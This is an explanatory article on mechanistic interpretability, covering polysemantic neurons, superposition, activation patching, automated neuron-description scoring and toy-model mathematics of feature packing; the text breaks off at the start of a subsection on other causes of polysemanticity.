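# Polysemantic features and incomplete circuits: judging what mechanistic explanations of AI models leave out

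## Neurons, features and circuits, and what a complete explanation would contain

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computation inside it. Developers design the training process but not the computation the network learns, so they usually cannot say how a model arrives at an answer. Many other explanation methods describe what the output is sensitive to but not how the model computes it, as Sawant and Krejčí point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an input that most influenced the output.

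*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts a network's decision-making as understood if knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. Researchers usually break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions.

An explanation produced this way can look convincing and still be inaccurate or incomplete. Many parts of a network respond to several unrelated concepts, so any single label misdescribes them. The parts a researcher identifies as responsible for a behaviour may also be only some of those that contribute to it.

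### Where the programme came from

The current line of work began with image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying the image classifier InceptionV1 one neuron and one weight at a time. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks consist of meaningful features, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different models.

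Olah and colleagues' best-documented case was a family of curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges, each at its own orientation. The team looked at which images activated these neurons, rotated the images to see whether the neighbouring detector responded instead, and worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves. They also set the weights by hand, following their account of the circuit, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when they edit its weights.

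The same essay described a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a neuron that responds to one concept monosemantic. Olah and colleagues saw polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle because, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection represents 25 pairings that nobody can examine separately.

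In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) reverse-engineered very small language models. These were transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, but they had at most two layers and no MLP layers, which contain the neurons. The researchers had made much less progress on MLP layers and called the omission a major weakness of the work.

### How a transformer produces a word

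A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

These vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The running total at one token position is the residual stream. If e is the token's starting vector, and a and m are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, then after two blocks the residual stream is

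x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

The residual stream carries information between layers and does no processing of its own. Because it is a plain sum, a researcher can isolate what one layer added and remove it.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, but not to later ones. It collects information from these positions in proportion to their weights and adds it to the stream at the current position. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the vector for "of" initially contains no information about the Colosseum, and only attention can move that information there.

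MLP layers work on each position separately. A neuron in an MLP layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The neuron's output then scales a fixed vector, which the layer adds back to the stream. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons have to share those dimensions.

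A forward pass ends when the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities. To write a longer text, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again.

### How a direction differs from a neuron

The numbers a network computes at one layer and one position form an activation vector. A neuron is one coordinate of such a vector, usually the output of one nonlinear unit in an MLP layer. A direction is a weighted combination of coordinates. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers often model it as a direction.

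Suppose a layer with two neurons represents whether a text is in French and whether it mentions a dog. In the simplest arrangement, each property has its own neuron, so French text gives the activations (1, 0) and a mention of a dog gives (0, 1).

If we now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, French text gives (0.71, 0.71) and a dog gives (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons respond to both properties. A French text about a dog gives the sum, (0, 1.41), so the first neuron is zero even though both properties are present. Labelling the neurons one by one would therefore be misleading, but the layer has lost no information. We can recover "French" by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the French direction and adding the results: 0 × 0.71 + 1.41 × 0.71 = 1. The same calculation with the dog direction also gives 1.

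In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a rotation like this to argue that polysemantic neurons can be a product of the coordinate system. Features are harder to separate when a layer represents more of them than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions must then overlap, so reading one feature picks up a false signal from others.

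The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Larger parts are not obviously better units either. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that attention heads are also polysemantic, and that some representations may be spread over several layers.

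A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. The components may be neurons, attention heads or directions. The proposal is a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the model.

### Changing a part and rerunning the model

The basic intervention is ablation, in which researchers replace a component's output, rerun the model, and compare the results. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on another prompt. Researchers usually call the last version patching.

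In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The experimenter runs a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. They then rerun the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the vector at one position in layer 20 with the vector saved for "Tower" at the same layer. The model now answers "Paris", so the saved vector carried enough information to switch the answer.

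The logit lens reads a vector from the middle of the network by applying the model's last step, the conversion to logits, directly to it. Applied to the layer-20 vector for "Tower", it ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. This suggests what information is available at that point, but it cannot show whether the rest of the model relies on that information.

The result of a test also depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the component's activations. According to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, setting activations to zero disturbs all the information they carry, including that the text is in English and that it concerns a location. Patching in activations from a prompt about another landmark, such as "The Louvre is in", changes only the landmark. But if an experimenter swaps a prompt about Angela Merkel for one about Joe Biden, patching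 will find the components that distinguish the two leaders and miss any that represent "political leader" or "the answer is a country", because these stay the same in both prompts.

The direction of the swap also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Suppose an experimenter replaces one component at a time in the working run with its value from a prompt of random words. Replacing the head, the neuron or the token vectors spoils the answer, so the experiment reveals every part of the circuit.

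If the experimenter instead starts from the random words and restores one component at a time, only the neuron brings "Prize" back, because restoring the head supplies "Nobel" without "Peace". Someone who ran only this test would report a circuit of one neuron.

Restoring components sometimes works better than breaking them. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, breaking either one alone has no effect, so the test misses both. Restoring them one at a time finds both. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, that breaking it tests whether it is necessary, and that neither result implies the other.

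### What a complete explanation would need

A complete mechanistic explanation of the answer "Rome" would name the internal units that represent the Colosseum, its location and the request for a city, and each unit would have to represent only one thing. If the "Colosseum" unit also responds to tax law, an arrow from it to "Rome" could represent the effect of either concept.

The explanation would also include every part that matters to the answer, including any that only take effect when another part fails. It would describe the connections the model actually uses. A substitute can give the same answers by another route, but an explanation based on it could go wrong as soon as someone edits the model or tries an unfamiliar landmark. Shi and colleagues say a useful explanation links a representation to the computation that produces it and to the later computation that depends on it.

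Researchers have not always stated such criteria. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that unexamined assumptions about what makes a good explanation may be guiding experiments. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift of attention from what researchers can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation.

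### Six claims about a feature

Shi and colleagues offer a useful tool for this, a ladder of six claims a researcher might make about a feature. The table uses plain-language versions of their names for the claims.

| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Present | The activations help to predict the feature, compared with a guess made without them |
| Readable | A stated type of decoder recovers the feature's value within a stated error |
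| Identified | The researcher has found the feature's direction itself |
| Substitutable | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| Mechanistically explained | The account predicts the effects of changes that nobody used in building it |

The ladder of claims is only loosely ordered. A later layer may use a feature even though no decoder recovers its value accurately. In the Colosseum experiment, moving a whole vector changed the answer, which is causal evidence, but this did not identify the direction within the vector that encoded the landmark. Each claim needs its own test, and some known results support one claim without settling the next.

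A poor score from a linear probe, a simple predictor trained on a network's activations, is weak evidence that a feature is absent. Suppose a network stores two independent yes-or-no features, each on 1% of the time, in a single number, adding 1 for the first and subtracting 1 for the second. A linear probe accounts for at most half of the variation in either feature. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately errs only when both features are on, so it accounts for about 99%.

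Reconstructing the activations accurately does not show which directions correspond to properties either. In the two-neuron example, the French and dog directions together reproduce every activation exactly, but so do the two neuron axes, which correspond to neither property.

Readable features may also go unused. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Hänni and colleagues on networks with random, untrained weights. A suitably constructed linear readout of such a network can recover whether both inputs in any given pair are on, even though the network was never trained to compute this. In trained language models, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that detect French text well but can contribute very little on their own. Ablating one raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

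A replacement model can match a language model's output exactly without explaining how the model produces it. Ameisen and colleagues replaced parts of a language model with more interpretable units, then added separate error terms for whatever those units failed to capture. These error terms make the output match the original exactly on any given prompt, and they would do so even if the units captured almost nothing.

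## Testing whether a neuron responds to one concept

Researchers usually develop and test a description of a neuron in five steps. They collect the inputs that activate it most, look at inputs that activate it more weakly, write the description, use it to predict activations on new inputs, and then change the neuron's activation to see how the output responds. The first four steps deal with when the neuron is active, and only the last tests what the model does with it.

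### Collecting inputs

A neuron's top-activating examples are the inputs on which its activation is highest. To find them, a researcher runs the model over a large collection of texts or images, records the neuron's activation on each, and sorts the results. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model. These neurons can have negative or positive activations, so they collected examples at both extremes. One neuron was most positive on phrases such as "east coast" and most negative on text about the Pacific Northwest. A list of only its highest activations would have left out the Pacific Northwest text.

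Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can also miss some of what it responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit in an image classifier whose top nine images all showed human faces, although it also responded to a cat and a lion. Another unit responded to flowers, but none of its top nine images contained any. In language models, Choi and colleagues found that some behaviours depended on activations below the top range, which their descriptions might not cover. A researcher can reduce this risk by dividing the activations into bands, from weak to strong, and sampling inputs from each.

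When a real input activates a neuron, researchers can't tell from that input alone which part of it matters. For image models, they can instead generate an input by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it helped raise the activation. This method, called feature visualization, tends to produce a single extreme example. To get a wider range, researchers generate several images at once and penalise similarity between them.

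*Feature Visualization* (2017) shows how generating several varied images, rather than one, can change the description of a neuron. For one neuron in InceptionV1, a single generated image suggested that it responded to the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that it responded to fur texture instead. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

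### The neuron for cats and cars

The same article introduced neuron 4e:55 (unit 55 in layer mixed4e), which Olah and colleagues later described as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its varied images showed cats and foxes, but also cars.

Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the neuron responds to a property cats and cars share, such as a pair of round, shiny objects that could be either eyes or headlights. If it did, the procedure that generated the images could have raised the neuron's activation by producing that property alone. Instead, it produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

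The case for calling the InceptionV1 neuron 4e:55 polysemantic depends on there being no clear category that includes both cats and cars. A neuron that responds to varied images is not necessarily polysemantic. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to many kinds of ball, which look quite different but clearly belong to one category.

The argument is persuasive but not conclusive. Someone still has to look at the images and judge that they share nothing important. Pushing the images apart can also add unrelated details, such as stray eyes, or make them differ in unnatural ways. Olah and colleagues tested their curve detectors in seven ways and still did not fully rule out a rare second kind of input that activated the neurons.

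### Scoring a written description

Examining neurons by hand is too slow for a language model with hundreds of thousands of them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the work by having GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, describe the neurons of the much older GPT-2 XL. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 read five top-activating excerpts of 64 tokens each and wrote a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by predicting its activation on every token of a new text, given only the description and that text.

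The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. If aₜ is the actual activation on token t, pₜ is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages, then

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(pₜ − p̄)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means they don't track it. The square of the score is the share of the variance that the description captures, so a description needs a score of about 0.71 to capture half the variance.

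GPT-4's descriptions reached that level for only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%. Just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI's summary of the study described most of those as not very interesting. A neuron may score low because its description is poor or because the simulator applies a good description badly, so a low score does not show that the neuron is polysemantic. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and that stronger models wrote better ones.

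A high score does not show that a neuron has one meaning either. Suppose a neuron is equally active on two rare, unrelated concepts and inactive otherwise. A description that names only one can score about 0.71, the square root of one half. If there are three such concepts and the description names two, it can score 0.82. A description that names all three can score 1, even though the neuron has three meanings.

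Later systems score higher, partly because they generate many descriptions and keep the best. For one neuron, Choi and colleagues' candidate descriptions ranged from "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, to a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. On neurons that people had also described, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the human ones.

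*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tried to describe each of a neuron's meanings separately. The system breaks a long draft description into single conditions, groups similar ones, and rewrites a description for each group over five rounds, using the score as feedback. Average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across four layers in each of three small language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The system found about five concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and slightly more than two in the other models.

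These counts may not be typical of all neurons, because Liu and colleagues studied only the 200 most frequently active ones in each layer. The system can also split one broad concept into several. One Llama neuron's three concepts were the fields or attributes that a program accesses, programming keywords such as "Select" and "fields", and function names with their parameters. All three concern computer code, so they are much more closely related than cats and cars.

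### Checking what the score rewards

A description's score can depend partly on how researchers choose the test texts. Bills and colleagues tested each description on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. A simulator can therefore score fairly well by predicting which texts activate the neuron, even if it cannot predict which words in them do so.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how much this could matter on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. The published files list each neuron's five top-activating texts first. Chen applied a rule that ignores the description and predicts activity on every token of those five texts and none elsewhere. The rule scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it could not have used this shortcut. But the comparison shows that a score of 0.160 is weak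 evidence of skill at predicting individual tokens.

Giving the simulator a description of a different neuron is a useful check on whether the score depends on the description. When Chen did this with a newer commercial model as the simulator, the average score fell from 0.197 to 0.017, so the original descriptions did carry information. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score a rule can achieve without using the description. Choi and colleagues also tested on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, so their higher averages need the same comparison.

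Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices about how to run the procedure accounted for most of the variation in scores. It examined the learned units of sparse autoencoders, but researchers score descriptions of neurons in much the same way.

### Changing the neuron's activation

Even a description that predicts a neuron's activations perfectly may leave out what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The neuron would get the same description and the same score in either case. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher could suppress the neuron and check whether the model becomes less likely to capitalise the next word.

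Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in two ways. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the inputs that mentioned the described concept and on no others, and they intervened on the neuron to see whether it carried the concept's effect on the model's behaviour. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect.

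A lack of causal effect is harder to interpret than the errors, because an accurately described neuron may have little effect when other neurons carry the same information. Even then, claiming that the model uses this particular neuron would be wrong, or at least incomplete.

### Comparing neurons with random directions

A neuron's top-activating examples can look meaningful even when the neuron has no special role. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, an early language model from Google. They represented each sentence by a vector of 768 numbers from the model's final layer and treated each coordinate as a neuron.

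Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, they showed characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across four collections of text, the team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

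The researchers then repeated the procedure with directions chosen at random, so there was no reason to expect any of them to match a concept. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or randomly drawn. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and only 14% of the sets of random sentences.

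The low figure for random sentences suggests that the annotators were not simply imagining patterns in the top-activating sets. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern was no evidence that a particular neuron meant anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the furthest sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space, which is why the pattern changes from one collection to the next.

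Anyone who claims that a model's neurons are meaningful should therefore run the same test on random directions in the same layer. Both tests should use the same texts, the same number of examples and the same people or model to write the descriptions, and annotators should not know which sets of examples come from neurons. The difference between the two results is the evidence. Bolukbasi and colleagues also advise testing on several collections of text.

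They annotated only 25 neurons, and these were coordinates of the model's final output vectors, not units in an MLP layer, so their result does not show that neurons are never special. Each MLP neuron passes through its own nonlinear function, which can favor features that line up with individual neurons. In image models, *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

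BERT also showed some patterns that were consistent across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five bands by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands in all four collections, far more than expected by chance. Because this test uses the whole range of activations, it can find regularities that are not visible in the top ten sentences alone.

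### Concepts without a name

A neuron that seems polysemantic may be responding to one concept that people do not recognise. OpenAI lists this as a possible reason for low scores. For example, a researcher who has never studied thermodynamics might conclude that a neuron tracking entropy has two unrelated meanings, because it responds both when a gas warms up and when two gases mix.

Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of neurons in InceptionV1, but eventually worked out that the neurons respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. This pattern helps the network find the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background. It has no everyday name, but it can be described in a sentence, and the tests that supported the curve detectors also work here.

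The objection can be tested once someone defines the supposed concept precisely enough to predict new cases. If 4e:55 responded to pairs of round, shiny objects, for example, it should respond to two marbles on a table. It would also be hard to explain the neuron's response to cat legs this way. Ruling out this concept would not rule out every other unnamed one, but a proposal that predicts nothing new gives no reason to think the neuron has one meaning rather than three.

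Earlier layers can also help show whether a neuron responds to one concept. *PURE* (2024) separates the meanings of a polysemantic neuron by finding which earlier parts of the network activate it on different inputs. If cats and cars activate a neuron through different routes, the network probably did not compute a shared property first. But a neuron can also respond to a single concept through different routes. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, then combines them in neurons that respond to dog heads facing either way.

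A researcher can also check how later layers use the neuron. If those layers treat its responses to cats and cars the same way, the network may be using one category that people would not have chosen. If they rely on other neurons to tell cats from cars, the single-concept explanation is much less plausible.

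## Why networks let several concepts share a neuron

Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors and does not require each neuron to have one meaning. The leading explanation for neurons such as 4e:55 is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it otherwise could, but with some confusion between them. However, a network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough dimensions to give each feature its own, so finding such a neuron does not show that superposition caused it.

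### A network small enough to check

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in a network whose features they chose themselves. The input is a list f of d feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Features that are usually zero are sparse. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than d, and then tries to rebuild it:

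h = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ of one feature, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value. To read feature i, the network takes the dot product of h and wᵢ, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. It then adds a constant, the bias, and applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. If every direction has length 1, the dot product is

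wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)

The first term is the value the network needs, and the sum is the interference from other active features. Directions at right angles do not interfere, but an m-dimensional space has room for only m of them.

Elhage and colleagues trained this network on five features in two dimensions. Each feature had a different importance, which is the weight its error carries in training. When the features were rarely zero, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

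### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is the earlier example of two independent yes-or-no features stored in a single number. Shi and colleagues work through it for any probability p that a feature is on. The first feature has direction +1 and the second has direction −1, so the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂. The network reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

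| f₁, f₂ | h | Readout | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | (1 − p)² |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | p(1 − p) |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | p(1 − p) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) | p² |

Each feature's average squared error is p², and its variance is p(1 − p), so the readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance. This is 99% when p is 1%, as stated earlier, but falls to 89% when p is 10% and zero when p is 50%.

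The table also shows why a linear readout does worse. To recover f₁, it would have to give 0 at h = −1, 0 at h = 0 and 1 at h = 1, and no straight line does that. The best line explains a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the share is

[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2

The p cancels, so a linear readout explains half the variance however rare the features are.

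The alternative to sharing is to store f₁ perfectly and always read f₂ as zero, which gives a total error of p. Sharing gives an error of 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below one half. When p is 1%, it is 50 times smaller. If the network instead always reads f₂ as its average value, sharing has the smaller error only when p is below one third.

### Three features in a plane

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the next case with colours. Red, green and blue have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane:

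red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of the colour vectors is −1/2. If only red is on, with value 1, the dot products of h with the three vectors are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers the values of all three colours exactly.

If red and green are both on with value 1, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The readout identifies the right colours but at half their strength. If all three are on equally, their directions cancel and h is zero, as it is when they are all off, so no readout can distinguish these two inputs. Similarly, a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) produces the same h as a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3).

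Spreading the directions out differently would not remove the interference. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared dot products, added over all ordered pairs of different features, must satisfy

Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

To see why, we can put the dot products between all pairs of features in a d × d table. Each diagonal entry is a feature's dot product with itself, which is 1, so the diagonal adds up to d. The table's eigenvalues, which measure how much it stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions, also add up to d, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when those m eigenvalues all equal d/m, so it is at least m × (d/m)² = d²/m. The squares of all the table's entries have the same sum. The diagonal contributes d, so the squares of the other entries add up to at least d(d − m)/m.

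For three features in two dimensions, the bound is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. The triangle meets it exactly, because each of its six ordered pairs contributes (−1/2)² = 1/4. Its two nonzero eigenvalues are both 3/2. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) also derives this value from the triangle's symmetry.

The triangle must have some overlap, but it has no error when only one colour is on, so the bound on overlap is not a bound on error.

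*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* describes how features divide up the available space. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it receives:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here |wᵢ| is the direction's length, and the sum includes the feature itself. For each corner of the triangle, the capacity is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and no arrangement can exceed that total. The features in Elhage and colleagues' trained networks clustered at the values for a few regular shapes:

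| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dot products | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |

Neighbouring features in the pentagon have a positive dot product, so ReLU alone does not remove the interference between them. The trained network removed it with a slightly negative bias, which also weakened the real signal, and used longer feature vectors to compensate. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such regular shapes were partly specific to their toy model.

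### Which features end up sharing

In the toy model, representing one more feature removes the error from ignoring it but adds interference with other features. Interference increases error only when a feature that causes it is active, so packing rare features together adds less error. As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, the most important ones were the last to start sharing dimensions.

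*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* analyses a simpler model in which the best allocation of dimensions to features can be calculated. The most important features get a whole dimension each, the least important get nothing, and those in between may get a fraction of one. According to Shi and colleagues, features get fractions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values. A yes-or-no feature that is on half the time has a kurtosis of 1, and one on 1% of the time has a kurtosis of about 98.

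How often features occur together also affects how a network arranges them. Elhage and colleagues found that features tended to take opposite directions if they never occurred together. Features that always occurred together took perpendicular directions if there was room, and otherwise lay side by side or merged into one. This would fit the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, because one small patch of an image rarely shows both.

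A narrow layer may leave some features out. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 equally important and equally common features, with an average of 50 active at a time. In narrow layers, the network represented one group of features about equally well and hardly represented the rest, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the layer widened, the second group shrank and then disappeared.

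The layer width needed to represent every feature grows in proportion to E log(d/E), where d is the total number of features and E is the average number active at once. Starting from 10,000 features with 50 active at once, doubling the total raises the required width by only 13%, but doubling the number active raises it by 74%. When some features were more common than others, narrow layers were more likely to represent the common ones. A search of a small model could therefore fail to find a rare concept because the model does not represent it.

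The benefit of sharing neurons depends on the nonlinear readout as well as on sparsity. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves this for networks that raise each output to an odd power instead of applying ReLU. With a cubic readout and very rare features, sharing can reduce the error by about m² times as much as any code without overlap, while a linear readout gives no such gain.

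### How many directions fit

The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, m. The dot product of two random directions is a sum of m small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is 1/√m. The chance that its size exceeds some tolerance ε is at most 2exp(−mε²/2). A set of N directions has about N²/2 pairs, so a random set can have every pair within the tolerance as long as N is below about exp(mε²/4).

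With a tolerance of 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions. Doubling the width to 8,192 squares that number, to about 780 million.

But a layer cannot use all these directions at once. If k features are active and each overlaps with the one being read by up to ε, the interference can reach kε. The width a layer needs therefore depends mainly on how many features are active together and on how the network reads them.

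Shi and colleagues compare two ways of reading features from h. A single linear map that works for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows roughly as k². Searching for the smallest set of features consistent with h needs a width of only about k log(d/k), given suitable directions.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues analysed only whether the readout in Elhage and colleagues' model identifies which features are active. With well-spread directions, it succeeds on every combination of up to roughly √m active features. If the features are active at random, it succeeds with high probability for up to roughly m/log d. A layer may therefore work well on ordinary inputs but fail on unusual combinations of fewer active features.

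### Computing with shared features

To store features, a layer only has to keep them distinguishable, but to compute new ones it has to combine the right inputs while limiting the interference it passes on.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Computing each absolute value separately takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, or 200 in all. When features were often active, each neuron served one feature and the network did not compute the rest. When features were less often active, neurons became polysemantic. Many had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so their strongest activations almost all came from one feature and their weaker ones from several. A list of top-activating examples would make such a neuron look monosemantic.

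In a similar network, the team traced how neurons handled the interference. One neuron multiplied feature A by 2 on the way in and by 1/2 on the way out, and did the reverse for feature B, so both features came out at the right strength. But when A was active, the neuron also produced a false signal of 2 × 2 = 4 in B's output, while an active B produced only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 in A's. Another neuron strongly suppressed B's output when A was active, and the final ReLU removed the resulting negative value. Someone who studied only the first neuron would wrongly conclude that A strongly promotes B.

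Adler and Shavit showed that computing results can require far more width than storing them. As Shi and colleagues explain, Adler and Shavit considered networks that must output n results, each indicating whether both inputs in a particular pair are on. If only a few results are true at a time, a layer can store them in a width proportional to log n.

To compute n results, one architecture must be able to produce them in any order, depending on its weights. There are n! orderings, so the weights must hold about n log n bits. A network with a fixed number of m × m layers and a fixed precision holds only about m² bits, so m must be at least about √(n log n). Ignoring constant factors, a network needs a width of about 20 to store a million results and about 4,500 to compute them. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that computes the results with close to the minimum width.

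The limit applies to an architecture that must handle the whole family of tasks, and one particular task may need much less width. For example, Hänni and colleagues designed a narrower network that computes every possible pair in a fixed order.

These constructions do not show that training finds similar solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about a network that Braun and colleagues trained to apply ReLU separately to 100 features using 50 neurons. The network made smaller errors than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which seemed to show computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the setup had also mixed the inputs together in the target output. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared.

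Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a version without the mixing. When they penalised squared errors, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. When they penalised the fourth power of the errors, which weights large errors much more heavily, it handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Whether a network computes in superposition can therefore depend on what training penalises, even when the features and the number of neurons stay the same.

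### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of dimensions

Several other processes can produce polysemantic neurons in a layer with room for every feature.

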